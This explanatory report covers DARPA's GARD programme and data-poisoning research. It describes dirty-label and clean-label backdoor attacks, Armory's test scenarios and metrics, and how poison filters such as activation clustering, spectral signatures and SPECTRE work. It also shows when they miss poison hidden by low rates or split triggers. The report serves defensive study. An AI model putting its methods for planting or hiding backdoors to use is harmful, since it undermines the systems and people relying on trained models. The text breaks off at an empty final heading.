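# DARPA's GARD programme and poisoned training data: data poisoning, backdoor attacks and their detection

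## What did GARD ask researchers to do about poisoned training data?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. It ran from 2019 to 2024 and paid universities and companies to protect machine-learning systems from people who try to fool them. Most of its public record concerns attacks that alter a model's inputs once it is in use. But DARPA also asked for work on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants.

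Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take in an image or a sound and output one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. An attacker can therefore tamper with the training data or with the inputs the model receives after training. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack using stickers on stop signs.

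### One stop sign, two attacks

Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a pattern of black and white stickers to fool an image classifier and put it on a real stop sign. In 100% of the lab images and 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle, the classifier assigned the sign to the wrong class they had chosen. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input at test time and does not tamper with the training.

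In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) also put a sticker on a stop sign, in one case a yellow Post-it note, but they had first tampered with the training data. The attacker adds the sticker to some of the training images, changes their labels to the class they want, and trains the network, which learns to link the sticker with that label. Their classifier mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. The choice of sticker hardly mattered. Eykholt's team had to search for a pattern that would confuse an existing network, whereas the attacker in *BadNets* can choose the pattern freely and so, as Gu and colleagues point out, can make it less noticeable.

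The Post-it case is a backdoor attack, which is poisoning that makes a model err when a chosen trigger (here, the Post-it) is present and behave normally otherwise. Stop signs are the source class (the true class of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified), and speed limit signs are the target class (the wrong answer the attacker wants). Gu and colleagues require the backdoored model to reach whatever accuracy the user demands on the user's held-out test images, and to give a different output from an honestly trained model on every input that carries the trigger. Researchers usually measure the first condition with clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and the second with attack success rate, which is the share of attacked test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

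The first condition makes backdoors hard to detect. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier one in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a whole class 99% of the time. Anyone who checked that model on ordinary test data would notice the errors, but a backdoored model would pass the same check.

That 10% is a poison rate. Some researchers measure poison rates as a share of the whole training set, and others as a share of one class. If there are ten classes of equal size, poisoning half of one class is a rate of 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second.

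The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker has to slip poisoned examples into the training set and later get an input containing the trigger to the finished model. Other poisoning attacks don't need the second step. Some target a few inputs that the attacker picks in advance and never alters, and others degrade the model's overall performance.

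The Post-it attack is a dirty-label attack because the altered images also carry false labels. A person looking through the data could spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps a label that looks correct. Clean-label attacks are a realistic worry wherever the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. NIST gives the example of malware collections, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software labels it.

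### The programme and its managers

DARPA's February 2019 news release on GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car's model that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. It gives no example of altered training data. Nextgov's report on a DARPA solicitation for the programme, published in January 2019 as *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI*, put more emphasis on poisoning and listed it among the most common ways to corrupt AI.

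Hava Siegelmann was GARD's programme manager at its launch but didn't stay to run it. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, recalled that another manager had started GARD and then had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper took over shortly before work began and was still in charge when DARPA (2021) released the programme's first public tools. It is less clear who ran GARD in its last months. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) cites Alvaro Velasquez on GARD's aims but identifies him only as "a program manager at the agency". The article also dates GARD's announcement to January 2022, about three years too late.

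DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month programme with phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, and told bidders to budget for a start on December 1, 2019. About halfway through, Draper told Federal News Network that 13 performers, DARPA's term for the organisations it funds to do a programme's research, were at work. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the public tools, which include a software testbed called Armory and an expanded version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD. By March 2024, funding was ending on schedule. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, and DARPA had already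 handed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme with a similar purpose alongside GARD. This programme, TrojAI, looked for backdoors in finished models. Searching a dataset for poisoned examples was outside its initial scope, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

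### What the call for proposals required

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's call for proposals of February 12, divides the work between teams that would develop theory and defenses and a single team that would build the testbed. No organisation could win both kinds of award, so no team would build the test for its own defense.

The first item on DARPA's list of things defenses should consider is "dataset poisoning in addition to inference time attacks". Inference here means running a trained model on new inputs. (DARPA ruled out data theft and privacy attacks altogether, although Nextgov took "inference attacks" to mean working out what data went into a model.) The list formally put poisoning on a par with evasion, but each defense team had to choose "between data poisoning attacks and inference attacks, or both", so a team could spend four years on GARD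 without ever looking at a poisoned dataset. DARPA set no minimum number of teams for poisoning, although it required every team that built defenses to work on still images.

DARPA "encouraged" the teams that built defenses to include ones against backdoors that come from poisoned data, but didn't require it. Poisoning scenarios could appear from Phase 1, but backdoor attacks entered the schedule only in Phase 2, which would run from December 2020 to May 2022 if the programme started on the budgeted date. The schedule lists "backdoor attacks, both poisoning and inference", perhaps only because a backdoor attack always involves both.

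DARPA required the testbed team, unlike the defense teams, to cover poisoning as well as inference-time attacks from the first phase, and to add new attacks as other researchers published them. GARD would therefore at least produce software for testing defenses against poisoned data, whatever the defense teams chose to work on.

Two exclusions in DARPA's call bear on poisoning. One covers methods that "focus solely on attack detection", on the ground that detection may be a useful part of a defense but doesn't fully address the problem. Elsewhere in the call, DARPA lists detection as a form of defense, so the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. It also refers to detecting adversarial inputs, and it's unclear how far DARPA meant it to apply to training data. The most natural reading is that DARPA wouldn't accept a method that only raises an alarm. On that reading, it would accept a filter,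 meaning a defense that tries to find poisoned examples and remove them before the final training, because a filter leaves the user with a model that works.

The other exclusion was developing new attacks to advance a performer's own research. Performers were to rely on published attacks, though GARD-funded researchers still published new ones. The rule is defensible because it kept a defense programme from turning into an attack programme and gave every team the same opponents. But a real attacker who knows about a defense will design around it. NIST describes this as the usual pattern with evasion attacks: researchers publish a defense after testing it against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks then break it. DARPA's plan offered some protection, since Phase 3 would introduce white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the system in full. The theory teams were the other protection,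 as Draper told Federal News Network that the theory was meant to cover "the attack we haven't thought of yet".

### How DARPA meant to score a defense

DARPA defined two main metrics. Each uses three of these four accuracies:

- N, the accuracy with no attack and no defense
- P, the accuracy under attack with no defense
- B, the accuracy under attack with an existing, baseline defense
- M, the accuracy under attack with the new defense

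The Defense Figure of Merit, DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P), is the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the new defense recovers. A score of 0 means it recovered none of that accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all of it. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P), divides the accuracy the new defense recovers by the accuracy the baseline defense recovers, so a score above 1 means the new defense did better.

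Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time without an attack and 15% of the time under one. A baseline defense brings it back to 45% and a new defense to 79%. Then DFOM = (0.79 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80, and DIBD = 0.64 / (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.64 / 0.30 = 2.13. The targets were as follows, with DFOM first and DIBD second:

| Type of input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
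| Image | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

As an image defense, the example meets the Phase 1 and Phase 2 targets but misses both Phase 3 targets. No defense could reach the Phase 3 target for DIBD here, because DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's, and this baseline already repairs 37.5% of the damage. Even a defense that restored the full 95% would score 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67. A DIBD above 3 is possible only when the baseline repairs less than a third of the damage, and a DIBD above 100 only when it repairs less than 1%. The later sound and video targets therefore made sense only if the existing defenses were close to useless. DARPA said it would weigh these numbers against other things, such as the computation required and the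 number of poisoned samples an attack needs.

The formulas fit evasion better than poisoning. DARPA's example of a baseline is "the Madry defense", which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, with their correct labels. This is a standard defense against evasion, but an odd baseline for a filter that removes poisoned training examples. For poisoning, someone would have to choose a different baseline (B), and DIBD depends heavily on that choice.

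The scores also depend on the choice of test inputs. An effective backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs. If a backdoored model scores 94.5% on clean images and an unpoisoned one scores 95%, then N − P is 0.005, and a half-point change from retraining could move DFOM from 0 to 1. To get a meaningful figure, the tester has to measure P and M on inputs that carry the trigger. But then a filter that removes a lot of good data along with the bad could lower the model's clean accuracy by ten points without changing either score. DARPA's extra metrics include false alarms only at inference time, whereas a filter's false alarms occur earlier, when it discards harmless training examples. DARPA left the design of the scenarios, and so the choice of which accuracies to measure, to a separate government evaluator working with the testbed team.

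## How did Armory test defenses against poisoned data?

To test a defense, Armory poisons a training set, applies the defense, trains a model and measures how the model behaves with and without the trigger. A configuration file specifies the dataset, attack, defense and model, so two teams can test different defenses against the same attack. Armory's developers at Two Six Technologies call each type of experiment a scenario.

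### One run with traffic signs

The traffic-sign scenario in Armory's *Scenarios* dates from December 2020, the month DARPA had planned to start the phase that introduced backdoor attacks. In the scenario, a sign-recognition system needs continual retraining, and its owner gets training images from less trustworthy sources, such as third parties and the internet. The scenario uses images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. Armory supplies a network called MicronNet untrained, because the attack takes place during training, but teams could use a different network if their defense needed one.

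A run with a dirty-label backdoor and a filter goes like this:

1. Armory takes some training images from the source class, pastes the trigger onto them and changes their labels to the target class.
2. It trains a first copy of the model on the poisoned data, and the filter uses this copy to decide which images look suspicious. (Some filters don't need a trained model.)
3. It removes the suspicious images and trains the final model on the rest.
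4. It tests the final model on ordinary test images from every class.
5. It pastes the trigger onto the test images from the source class and tests the model again.

The triggers are small image files, such as a peace sign or a group of bullet holes. They can be visible as long as they don't look suspicious, because in this scenario a person is at most passively monitoring the system. Bullet holes wouldn't look very out of place on a road sign. But Armory pastes them in digitally rather than using photos of real signs with holes, so the results don't show whether a trigger would still work at a distance, in the rain or from an odd angle.

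### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors

Armory's dirty-label attack works like the Post-it attack when the source class is stop signs and the target class is speed limit signs, except that the trigger might be a peace sign instead of a Post-it. In this scenario, the attacker can poison between 1% and 30% of the source class.

In the clean-label attack, Armory adds the trigger to images from the target class, here real speed limit signs, and keeps their correct labels. The network would learn little about the trigger from this alone, because it can already recognise a speed limit sign by its shape and digits. So the attack also makes faint changes to the pixels to weaken those natural features, which makes the network rely more on the trigger. It calculates these changes from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. At test time, the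 attacker puts the trigger on a stop sign and the network classifies it as a speed limit sign.

The scenario allows the clean-label attacker to poison 20% to 80% of the target class, a far larger share than in the dirty-label attack, presumably because a correctly labelled image gives the network less reason to learn the trigger. It also limits the faint changes the attacker makes to images. No pixel value may move by more than 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the change as a whole, δ, must satisfy ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (8/255)√N, where N is the number of pixels. The second limit allows a root-mean-square change of up to 8 steps per pixel.

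A later edition of Armory's *Scenarios* instead describes the clean-label attack as putting the trigger on source-class images that keep their labels. This looks like a mistake, because such images would teach the network to link the trigger with the source class, while the attacker wants it linked with the target class. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the fuller guide to these attacks, puts the trigger on target-class images.

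### Why overall accuracy hides a backdoor

After training, Armory reports four main figures:

- clean accuracy on all classes
- clean accuracy on the source class
- accuracy on all classes when the source-class test images carry the trigger
- attack success rate, measured on source-class test images that carry the trigger

When a backdoor works well, all four are high. The third is high even though the model is under attack, because the attack affects only one class. If the 43 classes of traffic sign were equal in size, losing one entirely would lower accuracy by at most 1/43, or about 2.3 percentage points. A model that was right 95% of the time in every class would still be right 92.8% of the time (0.95 × 42/43) while misreading every stop sign with the trigger.

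The third figure is more informative next to the first. Suppose a defense is in place and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94% when the trigger appears. Only one class in 43 has changed, so accuracy in that class must have fallen by 43 points, say from 95% to 52%. If the attack success rate is just 10%, the model is assigning the remaining 38% of triggered stop signs to some third class. The attacker no longer controls which wrong answer the model gives, but the trigger still does a lot of damage, which a team looking only at attack success rate would miss.

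The four figures don't measure how the trigger affects the model's predictions for other classes. Armory adds the trigger only to source-class images at test time, so a model that labels every sign with a peace symbol a speed limit sign could get the same scores as one that makes the mistake only with stop signs.

### A perfect filter and a random one

If the defense is a filter, Armory also counts how many poisoned images it caught and how many harmless ones it removed, overall and by class. These counts are hard to judge on their own, so the developers added two controls.

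The perfect filter removes every poisoned image and nothing else. It needs information that no real defense has, namely which images are poisoned, so the developers wrote it into the scenario's own code. Its results give a rough upper limit on what filtering can achieve. If the attack success rate is still 2% after perfect filtering, that 2% is probably ordinary confusion between the two classes, which a real filter is unlikely to remove.

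The random filter removes images by chance. In Armory's code, each training image has a 30% chance of removal unless the user sets another figure. At that rate, if 500 images in a training set of 50,000 are poisoned, the filter removes on average 150 poisoned images and 14,850 good ones. That leaves 350 poisoned images out of 35,000, so the poison rate is still 1%. The attack may still get weaker, because the model has fewer poisoned images to learn from. A real filter that removes 30% of the data needs to do better than the random filter to be worth using. A filter that removes 5% should be compared with a random filter set to 5%, not to the default.

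### Does the filter discard unusual data?

Many filters look for unusual data, but unusual data can be harmless. For example, a filter might remove most photos of stop signs at dusk, leaving a model that can't recognize stop signs at that time of day. The poisoning group within GARD developed two metrics for this problem, Model Bias and Filter Bias.

Armory first divides each class into a majority and a minority. It runs the data through a separate, already trained network and records the activations, which are the network's internal responses to each image. From these it computes each image's silhouette score, a standard measure of how well an item fits its own group compared with the nearest other group. Images with scores in a normal range form the majority, and the rest form the minority. The developers acknowledge that this is only one possible way to define a minority. The split depends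 on what the separate network happens to detect, and it may not match any group that a person would care about.

Call the two parts of a class C₁ and C₂, and write |C₁| for the number of images in C₁. If m counts the images that the final model classifies correctly and f counts the images that the filter removes, then:

Model Bias = m(C₁)/|C₁| − m(C₂)/|C₂|

Filter Bias = f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

Filter Bias and Model Bias both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that typical and unusual examples fare equally well. Suppose a class has 900 typical stop signs and 100 unusual ones. The filter removes 45 of the typical signs and 40 of the unusual ones, so Filter Bias is 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35. If the test set has the same make-up, and the final model gets 873 of the typical signs and 75 of the unusual ones right, Model Bias is 0.97 − 0.75 = 0.22, although accuracy for the whole class is 94.8%.

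Armory also reports a p-value from a chi-squared test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two parts fared the same. The developers describe a higher p-value as a sign of less bias. This can mislead, because the p-value also depends on the number of images, and the same gap in a class ten times as large would give a much lower p-value.

A third metric, filter perplexity, compares classes with one another. Let p(Cᵢ) be the share of the filter's false alarms that come from class i, and q(Cᵢ) the share of all the unpoisoned data that belongs to class i. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

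KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(Cᵢ) log [p(Cᵢ)/q(Cᵢ)]

Armory's documentation defines perplexity as exp(KL) and gives its range as 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The definition contradicts the range, because KL divergence is never negative and so exp(KL) is never below 1. The formula is probably missing a minus sign, since exp(−KL) has the stated range and rises as the distributions get closer.

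With ten classes of equal size and every false alarm in one class, KL is log 10. The printed formula gives 10, and the version with the minus sign, exp(−KL), gives 0.1. If the false alarms are spread evenly over two classes, exp(−KL) is 0.2, and if over all ten, it is 1. So when the classes are equal in size, exp(−KL) can be read roughly as the share of classes that contain false alarms. It doesn't depend on the number of false alarms, so a filter that wrongly removes ten images can get the same score as one that wrongly removes ten thousand.

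### Why 10% poison can mean 500 images or 5,000

Armory's users set a poison rate for each attack, but the rate doesn't always mean the same thing. For a dirty-label backdoor it is a share of the source class, and for a clean-label backdoor it is a share of the target class. For Witches' Brew, it is a share of the whole training set. (Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack without a trigger, which makes a model misclassify a few test images that the attacker chose beforehand.)

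The difference is large on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each:

| Rate in the configuration | Dirty-label backdoor | Clean-label backdoor | Witches' Brew, one target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 images | 50 images | 500 images |
| 10% | 500 images | 500 images | 5,000 images |
| 30% | 1,500 images | 1,500 images | 5,000 images |

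Witches' Brew alters only images from the target class, and at 10% it uses all 5,000 of them. Armory reduces any higher rate to 10%, so a chart of results from 10% to 30% would show the same attack throughout. A fair comparison with a 10% dirty-label attack would set Witches' Brew to 1%.

Armory's poisoning rates are easy to misread. One plotting script in its repository labels the horizontal axis "Fraction of dataset poisoned", although the dirty-label rate is set as a share of one class. The developers call the format of the poisoning configurations "complex and disorganized" and mention settings that seem to have been copied and pasted from file to file. Anyone comparing attacks or filters across Armory's scenarios should first convert the rates into numbers of images.

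### From traffic signs to object detection

GARD tested its defenses in rounds, and the repository has a folder of configurations for each round or group of rounds. The folder for rounds 1 to 4 has configurations for clean-label backdoors on traffic signs and a dirty-label backdoor on overhead images from the RESISC-45 dataset.

Round 5 greatly expanded the tests, adding CIFAR-10 and Witches' Brew. The folder has eight combinations of dataset, attack and trigger, each in five versions: one with no defense, one with each of the two controls, and one with each of two real filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures. A team could run all 40 experiments without writing its own configuration.

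Witches' Brew needed different metrics because it does not alter the test images. For this attack, the May 2022 edition of Armory's *Poisoning* replaces the four main metrics with accuracy on the images the attacker chose and accuracy on all the others. Confusingly, it calls the chosen images "triggers".

Round 6 added an audio attack, on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words. The trigger is a recording of clapping that Armory mixes in at a tenth of its original strength. The folder has configurations for poisoning 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the source class. The run at 0% shows how often an unpoisoned model makes the mistake the attacker wants. Round 6 also introduced Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack that keeps its trigger out of the training data, and DP-InstaHide, a defense that changes the training instead of filtering the data. For both the audio attack and Sleeper Agent,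 Armory has ready-made tests of defenses only at a poison rate of 10%, although an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would presumably use less.

Round 7 moved from classifiers to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. The four attacks come from *BadDet*, a 2022 workshop paper. All four are dirty-label attacks that alter a fraction of the training images, and Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* gives each its own definition of success:

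| Attack | What it does to a training image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | Puts a trigger inside the box of every source-class object and changes the labels to the target class | Share of triggered source-class objects that the detector labels as the target class |
| Global misclassification | Adds a trigger to the image and changes every label in it to the target class | Share of objects outside the target class that the detector labels as the target class |
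| Object disappearance | Puts a trigger inside the box of every source-class object and deletes the boxes and labels | Share of source-class objects for which the detector draws no sufficiently overlapping box |
| Object generation | Puts a trigger in a random spot and adds a fake box with the target label | Share of the fake boxes that the detector predicts |

The success rate for disappearance may include misses that the trigger didn't cause, because detectors often miss objects, especially small or partly hidden ones. Measuring how many of the same objects an unpoisoned detector misses would show how much of the rate this explains. For the regional and disappearance attacks, Armory drops any object whose box is too small to hold the trigger. This reduces the problem a little, but it also leaves many distant objects out of the scenario.

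Armory also reports average precision, a standard score for object detectors that combines how many objects they find with how many of their boxes are correct. It computes the score against the true labels to measure how much the attack harms the detector, and against the attacker's labels to measure how closely the detector's output matches what the attacker wanted. Model Bias and Filter Bias don't apply to object detection in their current form.

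*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing backdoor attacks on object detectors for relying on unrealistic assumptions and lacking physical validation. The second criticism also applies to Armory's digital triggers. The round 7 folder has one configuration for each of the four attacks but none with a defense, so it is less useful for comparing defenses than the folders for rounds 5 and 6.

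After GARD, Armory moved to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon project that develops tools for testing AI. The GARD version has an open-source licence, so anyone can copy and adapt it. Parts of it remained unfinished. For example, in Armory's repository, the results page for Witches' Brew on traffic signs contains only a title and the words "Coming soon".

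## How do the toolbox's poison filters work, and when do they fail?

GARD's baseline filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, are both older than the programme. Researchers at IBM and the University of Michigan published activation clustering in 2018 and released it in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). A team at MIT and Berkeley published spectral signatures the same year. The team's listed funders include the National Science Foundation and Google but not DARPA.

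ART also began outside GARD. DARPA described its own role as maturing the library, partly by adding datasets and evaluation methods. Armory takes many of its attacks from ART, and Armory's repository has a folder of experimental additions to ART, including code for the random filter and for gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew. So GARD made the two filters easier to test but didn't invent them.

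### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced the first filter in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). A backdoored network gives the same answer for a real speed limit sign and for a stop sign with a Post-it, but for different reasons. In the first case it responds to the features of a speed limit sign, and in the second to the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. That difference should be visible in the network's activations. The method has six steps:

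1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
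6. Decide which cluster, if either, is poison.

The last step is difficult because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether either cluster was poisoned.

The check that needs the least computation compares the clusters' sizes and flags any that is suspiciously small. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split more evenly. But two clean classes split 70 to 30, so a defender who thought an attacker might poison up to a third of a class would flag harmless images in both.

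Another option is the silhouette score, which Armory also uses to define its minorities. A high score means two clusters fit the data well, which suggests poison. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

The most reliable method was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use the new network to classify the images in it. Let l be the number of images that the new network assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is treated as poisoned. A network trained without the stop signs labelled "speed limit" will usually classify them as stop signs, so l is small and p is large. In the experiments, l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least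 3.54 for clean ones. The drawback is the extra training the method requires.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, clustering the trained network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poison. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, or on film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. Accuracy was still 99.9% on a more varied class, made by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 and poisoned with 4s, 5s and 6s.

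Chen and colleagues also found a quick way to repair a network. They gave the poisoned images their correct labels and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 passes through the data instead of the 80 needed to retrain from scratch. In a network trained on 33% poison, this cut the error rate on a mix of clean and poisoned images from over 30% to under 2% in every class.

However, these were fairly easy tests. The lowest poison rate was 10% of a class. For traffic signs it was 15%, because the team couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less. All the attacks were dirty-label attacks, which *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* identifies as the method's focus. A clean-label attack could defeat the retraining test even if the clusters separate well. Poisoned images labelled as speed limit signs would actually show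 them, so the new network may well classify them that way, and the test would then treat the cluster as clean.

### Spectral signatures

The second filter ranks the images in each class by how unusual they are, and removes the top of the list. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its features R(xᵢ) for each image xᵢ, meaning the activations of a late layer.
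2. For each class, compute the average features R̂ and subtract them from every image's features.
3. Find v, the direction in which the centred features vary most. (This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred features.)
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned images, and retrain from scratch.

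The method works when the poison determines the direction v. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and Δ the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned images. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this added variance is large compared with the natural variation among clean images, v roughly aligns with Δ, and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

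Tran and colleagues proved that a threshold on the score separates nearly all of the two groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, this condition requires the gap ‖Δ‖ to be at least √120, or about 11, times σ. At 1%, it requires about 24 times σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

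The team tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each with a small coloured mark as the trigger. With 250 expected poisoned images, the filter removes 375 images from the class, so at least 125 of them are clean even if it catches all the poison. The algorithm as written does this to all ten classes, since the defender doesn't know which one is the target, so it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. This loss did little harm on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed at about 92–93%.

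The filter can work even when it misses some poisoned images. In one attack on the bird class, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of them, but the rate after retraining was only 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed 7, and in most of the other attacks it missed ten or fewer. Like activation clustering, it failed when the team applied it to raw pixels.

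### What happens with less poison?

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested both filters against weaker and better-hidden attacks and proposed a replacement filter of the same name. Google and the National Science Foundation helped fund the work. In the simplest attack, they changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". The table gives the attack success rate after each defense, with the number of poisoned images removed in brackets.

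| Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% (471) | 82.0% (375) | 0.0% (500) |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% (103) | 90.4% (54) | 0.1% (249) |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% (0) | 84.2% (11) | 0.0% (122) |

Spectral signatures succeeds almost completely with 500 poisoned images but fails completely with 125. In the last row, it removed about 188 harmless images and no poisoned ones, and the attack success rate went up. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images.

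The result for 250 images is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which the filter usually caught nearly all the poisoned images. The choice of classes probably explains part of the difference. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, with 500 poisoned images each time, spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of them.

The comparison is less fair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster held the larger share of poison, which helps the method, but they also limited it to the same number of removals as the other filters. Suppose a cluster contains all 500 poisoned images and 2,250 clean ones. The original method would discard the whole cluster, which would remove the backdoor but also lose all 2,250 clean images. Removing 750 images at random from the cluster would eliminate only about 136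 poisoned ones.

An attacker can also hide more poison by splitting the trigger. In the two-pixel version, half the poisoned images have one altered pixel and half have another, and the attacker alters both pixels at test time. Each half shifts the features in a different direction. Spectral signatures removed only 172 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still worked 91.4% of the time.

Clean-label attacks gave a similar pattern. In one version, the spectral signatures filter removed all 250 poisoned images. When there were only 125, it removed one, although the attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time with no defence. So correct labels alone don't defeat this filter, and the amount of poison matters at least as much.

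### How SPECTRE finds weaker signals

Spectral signatures scores images along the direction in which they vary most, but that variation may come from the clean images. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The poisoned images make up 5% of the class, have the same spread, and are centred 6 units away from the clean images in the second direction. The total variance is 100 in the first direction and 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 ≈ 2.7 in the second. The filter therefore scores images along the first direction, where poisoned and clean images have the same distribution.

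SPECTRE rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.7, and the poison stands out. SPECTRE has to estimate the variation of clean images using data that contains poison, so it uses robust statistics, which are designed to limit the influence of a corrupted minority. In the one-pixel attack, the filter caught 249 of 250 poisoned images with the robust estimate and 203 with an ordinary one. In an attack that used two faint wave patterns as the trigger, it caught 124 of 125 with the robust estimate and none with the ordinary one.

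SPECTRE then scores each image by

τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)]

Here hᵢ is the image's whitened features, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened features in the class, and I is the identity matrix. α controls how much weight goes to the directions that still vary most. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α approaches infinity only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, that setting missed none, while using only the top direction missed 118.

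SPECTRE also has to choose how many dimensions to keep before whitening. If it keeps too few, it can lose the poison's signal, and if it keeps too many, it can't estimate the clean variation from the 5,000 images in a class. No fixed number worked for every attack. Keeping 100 dimensions caught 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case, so SPECTRE chooses the number separately for each dataset, which raised the worst case to 87%.

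SPECTRE can also fail. In a three-pixel attack involving airplanes and trucks, it removed 374 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. With dogs and cats, it removed only one of 125 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the features of clean and poisoned images before the layer that the filter examines.

These results also show how much DIBD, DARPA's score for improvement over a baseline defense, depends on the attack. We can estimate DIBD for SPECTRE, with spectral signatures as the baseline, by assuming that accuracy on triggered images rises by as much as attack success falls. In the one-pixel attack, SPECTRE would score about 1.0 with 500 poisoned images and about 89 with 250, although it removes the backdoor both times. With 125, it would score −3 because the baseline makes the attack more successful.

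### How much poison should the defender expect?

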